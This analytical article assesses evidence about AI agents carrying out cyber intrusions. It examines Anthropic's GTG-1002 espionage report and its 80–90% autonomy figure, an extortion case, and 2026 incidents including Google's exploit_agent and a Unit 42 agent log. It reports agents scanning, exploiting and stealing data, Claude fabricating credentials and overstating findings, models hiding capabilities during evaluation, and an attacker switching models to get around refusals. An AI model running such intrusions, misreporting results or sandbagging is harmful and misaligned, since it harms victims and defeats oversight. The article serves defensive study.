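# Controlled experiments as a check on reports of autonomous AI hacking

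## Two kinds of evidence about AI hacking

AI hacking is the use of artificial intelligence, at present mostly large language models, to break into computer systems. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have published accounts of intrusions in which software agents built on these models did most or all of the hacking. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported one such case, an espionage campaign, in 2025. Over the same period, researchers, companies and government institutes have tested how far such agents get under controlled conditions.

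Each time a developer releases a stronger model, it has to decide whether to block most offensive security work by default and allow it only for users it has vetted. Both kinds of evidence bear on that decision. Anthropic already restricts one of its models this way. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Organisations that want those abilities can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser restrictions.

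A field report describes a real intrusion and comes from a party that saw part of it, such as the model's provider, a security firm or the victim. In a controlled experiment, the evaluator sets the target, the tools and the rules, and records every attempt, including the failures. Irregular, a security firm that runs such experiments, observed in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that critics call strong test results artificial and dismiss real incidents as anecdotal. Both criticisms have some merit.

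### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation's network usually takes many steps. Attackers first find out which machines face the internet, what software those machines run and who works for the organisation. Then they get in (initial access), for example through a flaw in a program, a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. The first machine rarely holds what they want, so they find out which accounts exist, acquire administrator rights (privilege escalation) and move from one machine to the next (lateral movement) until they reach the data or controls they are after. Finally, they copy the data out, encrypt it for ransom or do damage. They try to avoid being noticed throughout.

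Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain, and helping with one stage is far from completing an intrusion. Suppose an operation has five stages and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the stages are independent, it will complete all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and an operation with ten such stages about one time in nine. Real stages are not independent, and an agent that can back up and try another route will do better, but the arithmetic helps explain why a high score on separate tasks need not carry over to a whole operation. The phrase "an AI-enabled attack" is also nearly uninformative unless one knows which stages the AI handled. Some tests skip the beginning of the chain and start the agent inside the network.

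### Agents, scaffolds and autonomy

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model proposes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the output, and the model picks the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, records what the agent has found, and often splits the job among several copies of the model. One model can perform very differently in two scaffolds, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together. Attackers also use different scaffolds, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) singles out the type of scaffold as the more durable way to tell high-risk attackers from the rest.

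Autonomy is how much of an operation an agent carries out without a person choosing, approving or correcting its steps. Researchers have proposed several scales for it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a six-level scale, from work without tools to a system that handles every security task in all conditions with no human intervention. Three levels are enough for weighing evidence about hacking.

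When AI assists with hacking, a person carries out every step and consults the model for help, such as explaining an error message, drafting a script or suggesting what to try next.

In supervised operation, the agent carries out steps itself, but a person approves the important ones and can stop or redirect it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) includes a level like this for teams that monitor an organisation's network, in which the system proposes a response and waits for an analyst's approval before any critical action. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes a looser version, in which a person oversees the sequence of steps and can halt it.

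In unattended operation, a person sets the goal and perhaps names the target, and the agent does the rest until it succeeds or gives up. A conventional vulnerability scanner does not qualify, because it can run through a fixed list of checks without a human present but does not decide what to do about the results.

A person supervising an AI agent may approve every command or only check in a few times over several days, and the second approach lets them attack many more targets in the same working week. An agent may also run 99 of 100 commands while the human's only contribution is to choose the victim or to decide that a supposed discovery is real. Saying that AI did nearly all the work would then be accurate about the commands but misleading about the decisions. Tests do not always show how autonomous an agent is, because they often measure autonomy indirectly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026),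 a survey of definitions and metrics, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

Developers care about the distinction because many of them have tied safeguards to it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the members' safety policies and finds that they converge on two warning signs. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a system that executes an attack from beginning to end without human intervention. Such a system is worrying mostly because of scale. Human operators are limited by their skill and working hours, while a fully autonomous system could work around the clock on many targets at once.

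### What a field report offers and lacks

Field reports describe real attacks, in which the target had its actual defences and the attacker had a motive and something to lose. A single well-documented case can also show that something is possible, whereas an experiment on a simulated network can only suggest it.

A model provider can read the exchanges between an attacker and its model, but it sees the victim's network mainly through those exchanges, so it may not be able to tell if the model overstates a success. Victims can examine their own networks but may not see the exchanges. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company had an unusually rich log of more than 17,000 events from the attacker's side to analyse, but when it published the account, it did not know which language model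 had driven the agents. Even a long log of actions does not necessarily reveal how often a person behind the agents stepped in.

Field data are also affected by how cases are selected. The largest collection so far comes from Anthropic, which examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from all the accounts it banned in that period because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment. Percentages drawn from them therefore describe well-documented offenders whom Anthropic caught. They leave out anyone who escaped detection and anyone who used an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines, where its developer can't monitor them.

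Failed attempts are the most serious gap. Imagine an agent that gets into one target in twenty. Someone who points it at fifty targets has a 92% chance of at least one success, and that success is what a victim or a security firm will write about. An agent that gets in nine times out of ten could produce an identical report. These are very different machines, and the report alone cannot tell them apart. (The example also cuts the other way. If attempts are cheap, an agent with a 5% success rate is a real danger, so a low score in a test is not automatically reassuring.)

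Field reports have no comparison group either. To know what the AI contributed, one would want to see the same crew attack the same target with their earlier tools, and that never happens. The writers also have an interest in how the attack is described. A provider that describes a formidable attack makes its own model look powerful, and a victim looks less careless if the attacker was something new. These interests don't justify disbelieving the reports, but they are a good reason to prefer ones with details that outsiders can check.

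### What a controlled experiment offers and lacks

An evaluator who builds the target knows every flaw in it, so they know what the agent missed as well as what it found. They can repeat the attempt to calculate a success rate, and change one thing at a time, such as the model, the scaffold or the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt), to see what difference it makes. Experiments can also supply the missing comparison group. In an uplift study, researchers assign participants, usually at random, to work with either an AI model or existing tools such as a search engine, and compare how much each group achieves.

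Repeating a trial only helps if it is repeated enough times. An agent with a true success rate of 25% will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that an agent cannot do something.

Most of the evidence outside field reports comes from three settings. One is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a contest or test in which solving a security puzzle reveals a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is unambiguous, but the agent has an explicit objective, which real intruders often lack, and the model may have been trained on published solutions.

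A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. It lets evaluators follow an agent through several stages of an intrusion, from machine to machine. Ranges often have no active defender, meaning a person or system that detects and responds to an attack in progress.

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders for reporting valid security flaws. This kind of evidence falls between experimental and field evidence because the systems are real and in use, but the hunter has permission and no need to hide. Public rankings of bounty hunters draw on the reports they submit, so they omit the days hunters spent on targets where they found nothing.

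Test results can overstate or understate what a model can do. A range without defenders doesn't penalize an agent for noisy activity that could get it detected, and a puzzle with one known answer doesn't require it to decide what is worth attacking. Irregular emphasizes this difference between a well-bounded puzzle and an open-ended, uncertain environment. A clumsy scaffold or a small token budget can hide a model's abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum lists models that conceal their capabilities during evaluation among the problems developers still have to address. Developers also use different methods to draw out a model's best performance, which makes their scores hard to compare. The Forum recommends using several evaluations and other sources together to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient.

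### Why safeguards also cost defenders

The quality of the evidence matters largely because blocking offensive work would also hinder defenders, who need largely the same knowledge and techniques as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The same request could come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone looking for a way into somebody else's system that runs it.

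Anthropic has separated activities with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. It blocks the dual-use work by default but can unblock it for verified defenders. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of October 2026, anyone may still use its generally available models to review code for security, find flaws in their own source code or sort through security alerts. But its filters may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, which are both routine defensive tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had also received refusals when they asked earlier models dual-use questions.

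Better filters block less low-risk work. Pogorelec reported that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and the company considers the new safeguards just as robust. If the company is right, many of the earlier blocks stopped work that posed little danger.

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* lists several options between allowing and refusing a request, including answering while monitoring the user and answering only after an identity check. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the policy institute IAPS, names three broad approaches: promote access, manage access, or deny by default.

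Vetting also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements, that people can fabricate credentials, and that manual checks are hard to scale. Independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters can apply to Anthropic's programme, but only for its "Defense" tier, and OpenAI accepts applications for its more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, only from organisations.

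Defenders may also discover in the middle of an emergency that they need a less restricted model. When Hugging Face began to analyse the log of its intrusion, it first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. It did not take this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident.

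## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to spy on companies and governments, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. It calls the group GTG-1002. The three main sources all come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They are *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a shorter post with the same title, and testimony to Congress a month later by Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

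### What happened, according to Anthropic

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's misuse-detection systems flagged suspicious activity, and the company began to investigate. Graham testified that the activity was flagged within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. Over the following ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

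The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and Graham said most of the attempts failed. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by reporting breaches at 30 or more organisations, confusing the number targeted with the number breached.

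The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold divided the job into tasks, handed them to separate copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tested stolen credentials, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. It worked on several targets in parallel and could resume after a break without an operator having to reconstruct its progress. Its notes also let operators hand work to one another. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

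People chose the targets and decided whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to get deeper into a network, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic put the number of critical decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that Claude would return a list of a target's systems and wouldn't start testing them until a person had reviewed it. Claude worked unattended for long stretches between approvals, but Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

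Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its November report didn't give the grounds. Graham named three in December: technical evidence from the infrastructure the attackers used to hide, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry was unfamiliar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". Other hackers could imitate the working hours and choice of targets, and the public can't inspect the infrastructure, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*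 (2026) uses the weaker wording "suspected" state-sponsored, but doesn't mention any change in the company's view.

### What the 80 to 90 percent figure rests on

Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, volume and patterns of the activity it could see in traffic to its model. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. The attackers also sent Claude far more data than it returned as text. Anthropic took this to mean that Claude was analysing stolen material itself rather than writing explanations for someone to read.

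A person can't type several instructions per second, so the request rate is good evidence that nobody was directing each step by hand. It is much weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because the scaffold, ordinary software that people had written beforehand, also ran at machine speed. Anthropic describes the scaffold as managing the transitions between phases, so some of what looks like the model's autonomy was a plan that programmers had already written. Request rates can't distinguish the two.

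The request rate is also the only figure Anthropic has corrected. Its post originally claimed "thousands of requests per second". The day after publication, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is at least hundreds of times lower. Its edit note lists only one other change, an extra link. At two requests per second, three thousand requests would take 25 minutes. The corrected rate still supports the conclusion that no person was typing the commands.

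The humans' share of the work is harder to observe than Claude's. Anthropic can read what operators send to Claude, but if they test a password themselves, read a stolen file or discuss whether to continue, Anthropic sees at most a pause. Operators probably did a fair amount of such work, because Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Attackers therefore had to validate all of its claimed results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The estimate would miss any checking done outside Claude, so I expect it understates the human share.

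Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how its own model is used, but it expects that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may well be right, though the evidence from this campaign doesn't cover other companies' models.

### How the share depends on what one counts

Anthropic has described the 80 to 90 percent figure in several ways. In the full report it is a share of "tactical" work, and in the shorter post a share of the whole campaign. Graham called it a share of the campaign's tasks in his written testimony, and a share of "the work that previously required humans to do" in his spoken statement. These are different quantities, since choosing whom to spy on, for instance, is part of a campaign but isn't tactical work.

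Anthropic's report includes a table for an example in which Claude found a flaw in a target's system, exploited it and began to explore the network behind it. Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The human share of the time is smallest if the operator took two minutes and Claude four hours:

2 ÷ (2 + 240) ≈ 0.8%

It is largest if the operator took ten minutes and Claude one hour:

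10 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 14.3%

The operator therefore contributed between about 1 and 14 percent of the working time, and the AI contributed 86 to 99 percent. Most of the AI's range is above Anthropic's headline figure. For the human share to reach 20 percent, the operator would have had to work 15 minutes for every hour that Claude worked.

Counting actions is another way to estimate the AI's share of the work. The same table lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, who reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation, which puts the AI's share at 88 percent. A second table, about stealing data from a database, lists nine actions by Claude and two by the operator, or 82 percent. Both results fall within Anthropic's range, but Anthropic doesn't say that it counted this way, and the percentages would have been different if its staff had listed the work in smaller steps.

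If one counts permissions to escalate, the AI's share is zero, because a person gave all of them.

| What one counts | AI's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time, exploitation example | 86–99% | 1–4 hours for the AI, 2–10 minutes for the operator |
| Time, database example | 86–99% | 2–6 hours for the AI, 5–20 minutes for the operator |
| Actions, exploitation example | 88% | 14 of 16 listed actions |
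| Actions, database example | 82% | 9 of 11 listed actions |
| Labour | about 91% | Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager |
| Permissions to escalate | 0% | A person approved each one |

None of these counts includes building the scaffold, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Anthropic hasn't published how long it took, but invented numbers show how much it could matter. Suppose two people spent a month on it, or about 320 hours, and all 30 targets went through both of the examples above at the longest times given, which adds 300 hours for the AI and 15 for the operators. People would then have worked slightly more than half of the total hours. If the group reused the same scaffold on 300 targets, the human share would fall to about 14 percent. Because the scaffold only has to be built once,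 this way of working becomes more worrying the more often attackers repeat it.

The approvals are also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators rejected Claude's proposals. The operation depended heavily on their judgment if they rejected half of them, but very little if they approved everything. Anthropic's tables list reviews of two to ten minutes for up to four hours of work by a model that often exaggerates, so either the reviews were cursory or much of the checking took place where Anthropic couldn't see it. In the database example, the operator reviewed the work after Claude had already created a hidden account for getting back in and downloaded the results. A person still decided what the group would finally take away, but by then the victim had already suffered much of the harm.

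Developers' safety policies converge on two warning signs: AI that executes an attack from beginning to end without human intervention, and AI that gives advanced abilities to people with little expertise. GTG-1002 showed neither, since humans intervened in the attack and Graham described the attackers as a sophisticated and well-resourced group. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups can now "potentially" carry out attacks like this one, but that is a prediction. The campaign does support the claim that a skilled operator with a good scaffold can handle far more targets than before.

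### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from a case it had published three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In that case, a cybercriminal it calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to release it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from loose instructions.

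According to the November report, humans in the extortion case "remained very much in the loop directing operations", whereas GTG-1002's operators stepped in only at a few points. The two cases fit a trend that Klein described to CyberScoop. In March 2025, attackers were copying and pasting text from a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to write scripts faster, and by September they had a system that ran for hours between approvals.

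However, Anthropic's description of the extortion case in August doesn't fit this contrast very well. Anthropic wrote that the extortionist had used Claude Code to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. In an interview relayed by OODA Loop, a security news site, Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Anthropic had also already claimed in the August report that a single operator could have the impact of an entire criminal team. If anything, Claude seems to have decided more about which data to steal in the extortion case than in September, when a person had final approval of that choice.

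The two accounts can be reconciled. A person may guide an agent closely through a live break-in and still leave many choices to it, and Anthropic describes Claude in its August report as giving "real-time assistance" during intrusions. But the company gave no percentage for the extortion case, so we can't measure how much autonomy grew between the two. Comparing the numbers of victims doesn't help either, because the extortionist looked for whatever was vulnerable, while GTG-1002 pursued targets that someone had picked for their intelligence value and that were presumably better defended.

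### Objections and replies

Many security specialists were sceptical of the November report, most commonly because they couldn't check it. Accounts of an intrusion usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can search for in their own networks. Anthropic published none, so defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them, as Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender similarly called the claims bold, speculative and without verifiable evidence. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on a China-linked group that it believed was using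 language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham added that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This is a reasonable answer for organisations that received the indicators, but it leaves everyone else unable to look for the intruders or test Anthropic's account.

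I think the missing indicators matter less for the question of autonomy than the critics implied. They could confirm an intrusion, but an address or a malicious file looks the same whether a person or a model used it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for more useful evidence, namely prompts, code samples and failures. She credited Anthropic for coming forward, but CyberScoop quotes her as saying that outsiders still didn't know where the model had hallucinated, how often humans had to intervene or which tasks standard tools could have done. Graham's testimony added some totals and a list of limitations, but no logs from which anyone could recalculate the 80 to 90 percent.

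Other critics doubted that the model could have worked so well. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get more out of these models than anyone else can. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time". Murray also questioned the model's reliability, and suggested that hallucinations might explain why the hackers succeeded against so few of their targets.

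The 90 percent is the AI's share of the work, not the success rate that Tentler's question assumes, so an agent can reach it in an operation that fails. Most of these operations did fail, and Anthropic's description of an agent that invents credentials and exaggerates its results sounds like the unreliable tool that Tentler knows. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, took the failures as evidence for Anthropic's account instead of against it. He thought the autonomy was probably overstated, but he counted the hallucinations and the small number of victims among the details that "ring true".

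If "a handful" means three to five, the attackers got into 10 to 17 percent of their targets. This low rate is informative because few field reports give even a rough count of failures, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic banned the accounts while the campaign was under way, so the attackers may not have finished some attempts, and the operators may have decided not to proceed with others. Even a few successes can matter a great deal, and Anthropic says the organizations breached included major technology companies and government agencies.

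Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders already have ways to detect. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies, and that she found the 90 percent figure hard to believe. She thought the campaign was a hybrid, in which an AI coordinated the work while humans supervised the critical decisions.

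Anthropic's report says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The company argues that the novelty lay in how the attackers combined the tools. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed. He called the attacks "trivial" and said the frightening part was the AI's role in orchestrating them.

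Anthropic's researchers later tried to support this with data in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared GTG-1002 with the other accounts in the company's collection of 832 banned ones. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The median account used 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many as GTG-1002. The researchers gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, against an average of 46.8, and attributed the difference to the way its scaffold chained the techniques together. This shows that counting techniques misses something, but the score is not an independent measurement of autonomy. Anthropic devised it, and it adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. A state-backed group that breaks into government agencies would score highly on the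 first and third even if people had done most of the work.

Without a comparison group, none of this rules out that conventional automation could have achieved the same results.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security professional Daniel Card dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt. The BBC observed that AI and security companies both have an interest in stories about AI hackers, because these stories draw attention to their products, and Anthropic did advise defenders to adopt AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that regulators would eliminate open models. (Meta had released such models itself, so LeCun had a stake in the matter as well.)

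Anthropic said it published the report to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. Its motives are hard to judge from outside, but the report's content is some evidence that it was not purely marketing. A company writing an advertisement would probably not have dwelt on how often its product made things up, or admitted that spies had gone undetected for long enough to use it against government agencies. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to distrust the headline percentage, which depends on the method of counting, than to doubt that the intrusions happened.

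The choice of model puzzled people too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own tool than to use a closely monitored American product. She speculated that the hackers wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. But Graham testified that the group went to great lengths to conceal its activity. A simpler possibility is that Claude was the best tool available to them and they accepted the risk of being caught.

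Even some sceptics thought defenders should prepare for more attacks of this kind. Murray wrote that it would be foolish to assume AI-enabled hacking will stay as limited as it was in this campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

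## Intrusions reported in 2026

In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents. In April, Google vice president Sandra Joyce indicated that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026). In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed someone had developed with AI. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it.) The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought that finding it first might have prevented this.

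According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026), Google described agents in early September that handled several stages of an operation under human direction, but it had not yet seen a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild. On 16 November, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI activity among attackers had crossed "a significant threshold".

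The change may have taken longer than the ten weeks between the two reports. SiliconANGLE noted that the September report covered activity from the second quarter, so the report contained little about what attackers did over the summer.

### The server behind the November announcement

Google's finding came from a server that attackers had left exposed to the internet. The server held a system that Google calls exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes it as connected to several language models. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. Patches are useful to attackers because many organisations don't install them immediately.

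The server also held stolen data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code. Google did not name a group or state. The comments are decent evidence that a Russian speaker worked on the software or used it, but hackers copy each other's tools, and anyone can plant a comment.

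Otto describes the operation as the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without any human involvement. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026): it was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access. Her claim covers an intrusion only up to initial access. For the later stages, Google found scripts that could explore a network, guess passwords and maintain access, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether an agent or a person ran them. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system "set up" to get from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

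The code is good evidence of how the system was meant to work, and the stolen data show that someone broke into at least one system. Connecting the two requires a record of which break-ins the agent carried out. Vanderlee's statement implies that Google has such evidence, but neither Otto nor Riley describes it or says how many victims there were.

### A similar server with surviving logs

A case from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows why that record matters. Its researchers examined another attacker's server, which also held an autonomous hacking agent and evidence of successful break-ins. The agent had exposed the server by accidentally publishing its operator's files online, including logs of the agent's own actions.

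The operator was a Chinese speaker who ran the agent on DeepSeek, a language model from China. In a session from 7 May 2026, the agent picked a product with a known flaw, found that the exploit wouldn't work on the systems it could reach, and moved on to a more widely used product. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task. The agent found 25,209 installations of the second product in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three had vulnerable versions, but the exploit also needed a page that was accessible without a login. The agent found no such page, and the recovered log ends without a break-in.

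The operator had more success with conventional manual methods, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous attacks, and a deleted list may have contained others. Without the logs, it would have been easy to credit the agent with the thefts. Google's case may be different, but finding an agent and stolen data on the same server isn't enough to show that the agent stole the data.

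Unit 42 nevertheless concluded that autonomous attacks are viable and that this one failed narrowly. That conclusion has some support. If one installation in a hundred had the necessary page open, the full list would have contained about 250 usable targets, but a random sample of 40 would have missed all of them about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The failure is therefore little evidence of what would have happened if the agent had kept going. However, Unit 42 also says that the workflow confirms a "functional, end-to-end" capability. This claim is too strong because the agent never got in, so the session contains no evidence about how it would have handled the rest of an intrusion.

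### Servers compared with a provider's own records

Anthropic had to infer GTG-1002's autonomy largely from the speed of requests to its model. Investigators who have an attacker's scaffold can read the code to see whether it ever pauses for approval and which other companies' models it uses. They can also examine stolen data directly, whereas a provider may have only the model's output as evidence of what was stolen.

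But a server doesn't necessarily contain the attacker's conversations with the models. In Unit 42's case, the attacker had limited what Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stored locally, so Unit 42 found no chat logs from it. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that, before Unit 42 got in touch, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the restrictions on Western models probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. That is plausible, but cost or convenience could also explain the choice.

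A provider can also miss an attack in its own traffic when it looks like an ordinary customer's activity. Anthropic described a hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on access keys stolen from its customers, mixing the malicious requests with those of the keys' rightful owners.

Exposed servers, like the accounts that providers ban, are a selective sample, because researchers only find the ones that attackers left unsecured. According to CyberInsider, Google found another exposed server before its September report, with an agentic platform that managed more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Google didn't consider this fully autonomous hacking. Attackers who secure their servers may also build better agents, in which case these finds would understate what the best groups can do.

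Google observed in November that agents working without restraint tend to be noisy, which makes them easier to detect. In a Unit 42 report from the same month, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns whose autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Investigators may therefore overlook closely supervised agents, because these agents' work looks more like a human's.

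### Campaigns measured in hours and days

In the best-known case in Google's September report, a criminal broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to attack others, carrying out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run the campaign, which compromised thousands of third-party credentials. AI agents managed the scanning and fixed errors without manual intervention.

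According to ITPro's opening sentence, the agents also broke into the cloud infrastructure. Its later description suggests that the attacker broke in first and then deployed them, and SiliconANGLE gives the same order. The attacker had also prepared some of the instructions in advance, so the six hours may exclude a good deal of human work. These accounts clearly describe one compromised organisation. The thousands of credentials are not a count of victims, since one company can lose hundreds and some may never have been used.

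A campaign against users of PaperCut's print management software affected far more organisations. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in the software as zero-days in late August. Four days after the flaws became public, GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attacks across the internet, tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruders gained control of the network's central administrator account within minutes. Riley writes that the attackers are believed to have built their exploits with language models, and Information Age adds that they used the models to compile lists of targets. This is good evidence of speed and scale, but neither source specifies how much people directed the attack. Defenders were fast too, with the security firm Huntress and other researchers using language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure.

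Much of what AI produces in these races is useless. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

### Anthropic's September cases

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 has the most detail about what people still did. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it presents them as the most notable cases, not typical ones. These are the five main hacking operations:

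| Operation | Targets and reported break-ins | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail records taken from at least 8 | Made each targeting decision and refined the AI's workflows |
| GTG-50014, data theft and extortion | Data taken from roughly 200 customers of one software provider and thousands of customers of another | Set general goals and demanded payment |
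| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations targeted; break-ins described at 3 | Built the workflows, used their output and took part in intrusions |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days; no total for break-ins | Defined the scope of the attack on each target |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations targeted; internal access to at least 14 | One person chose the targets and directed the agents |

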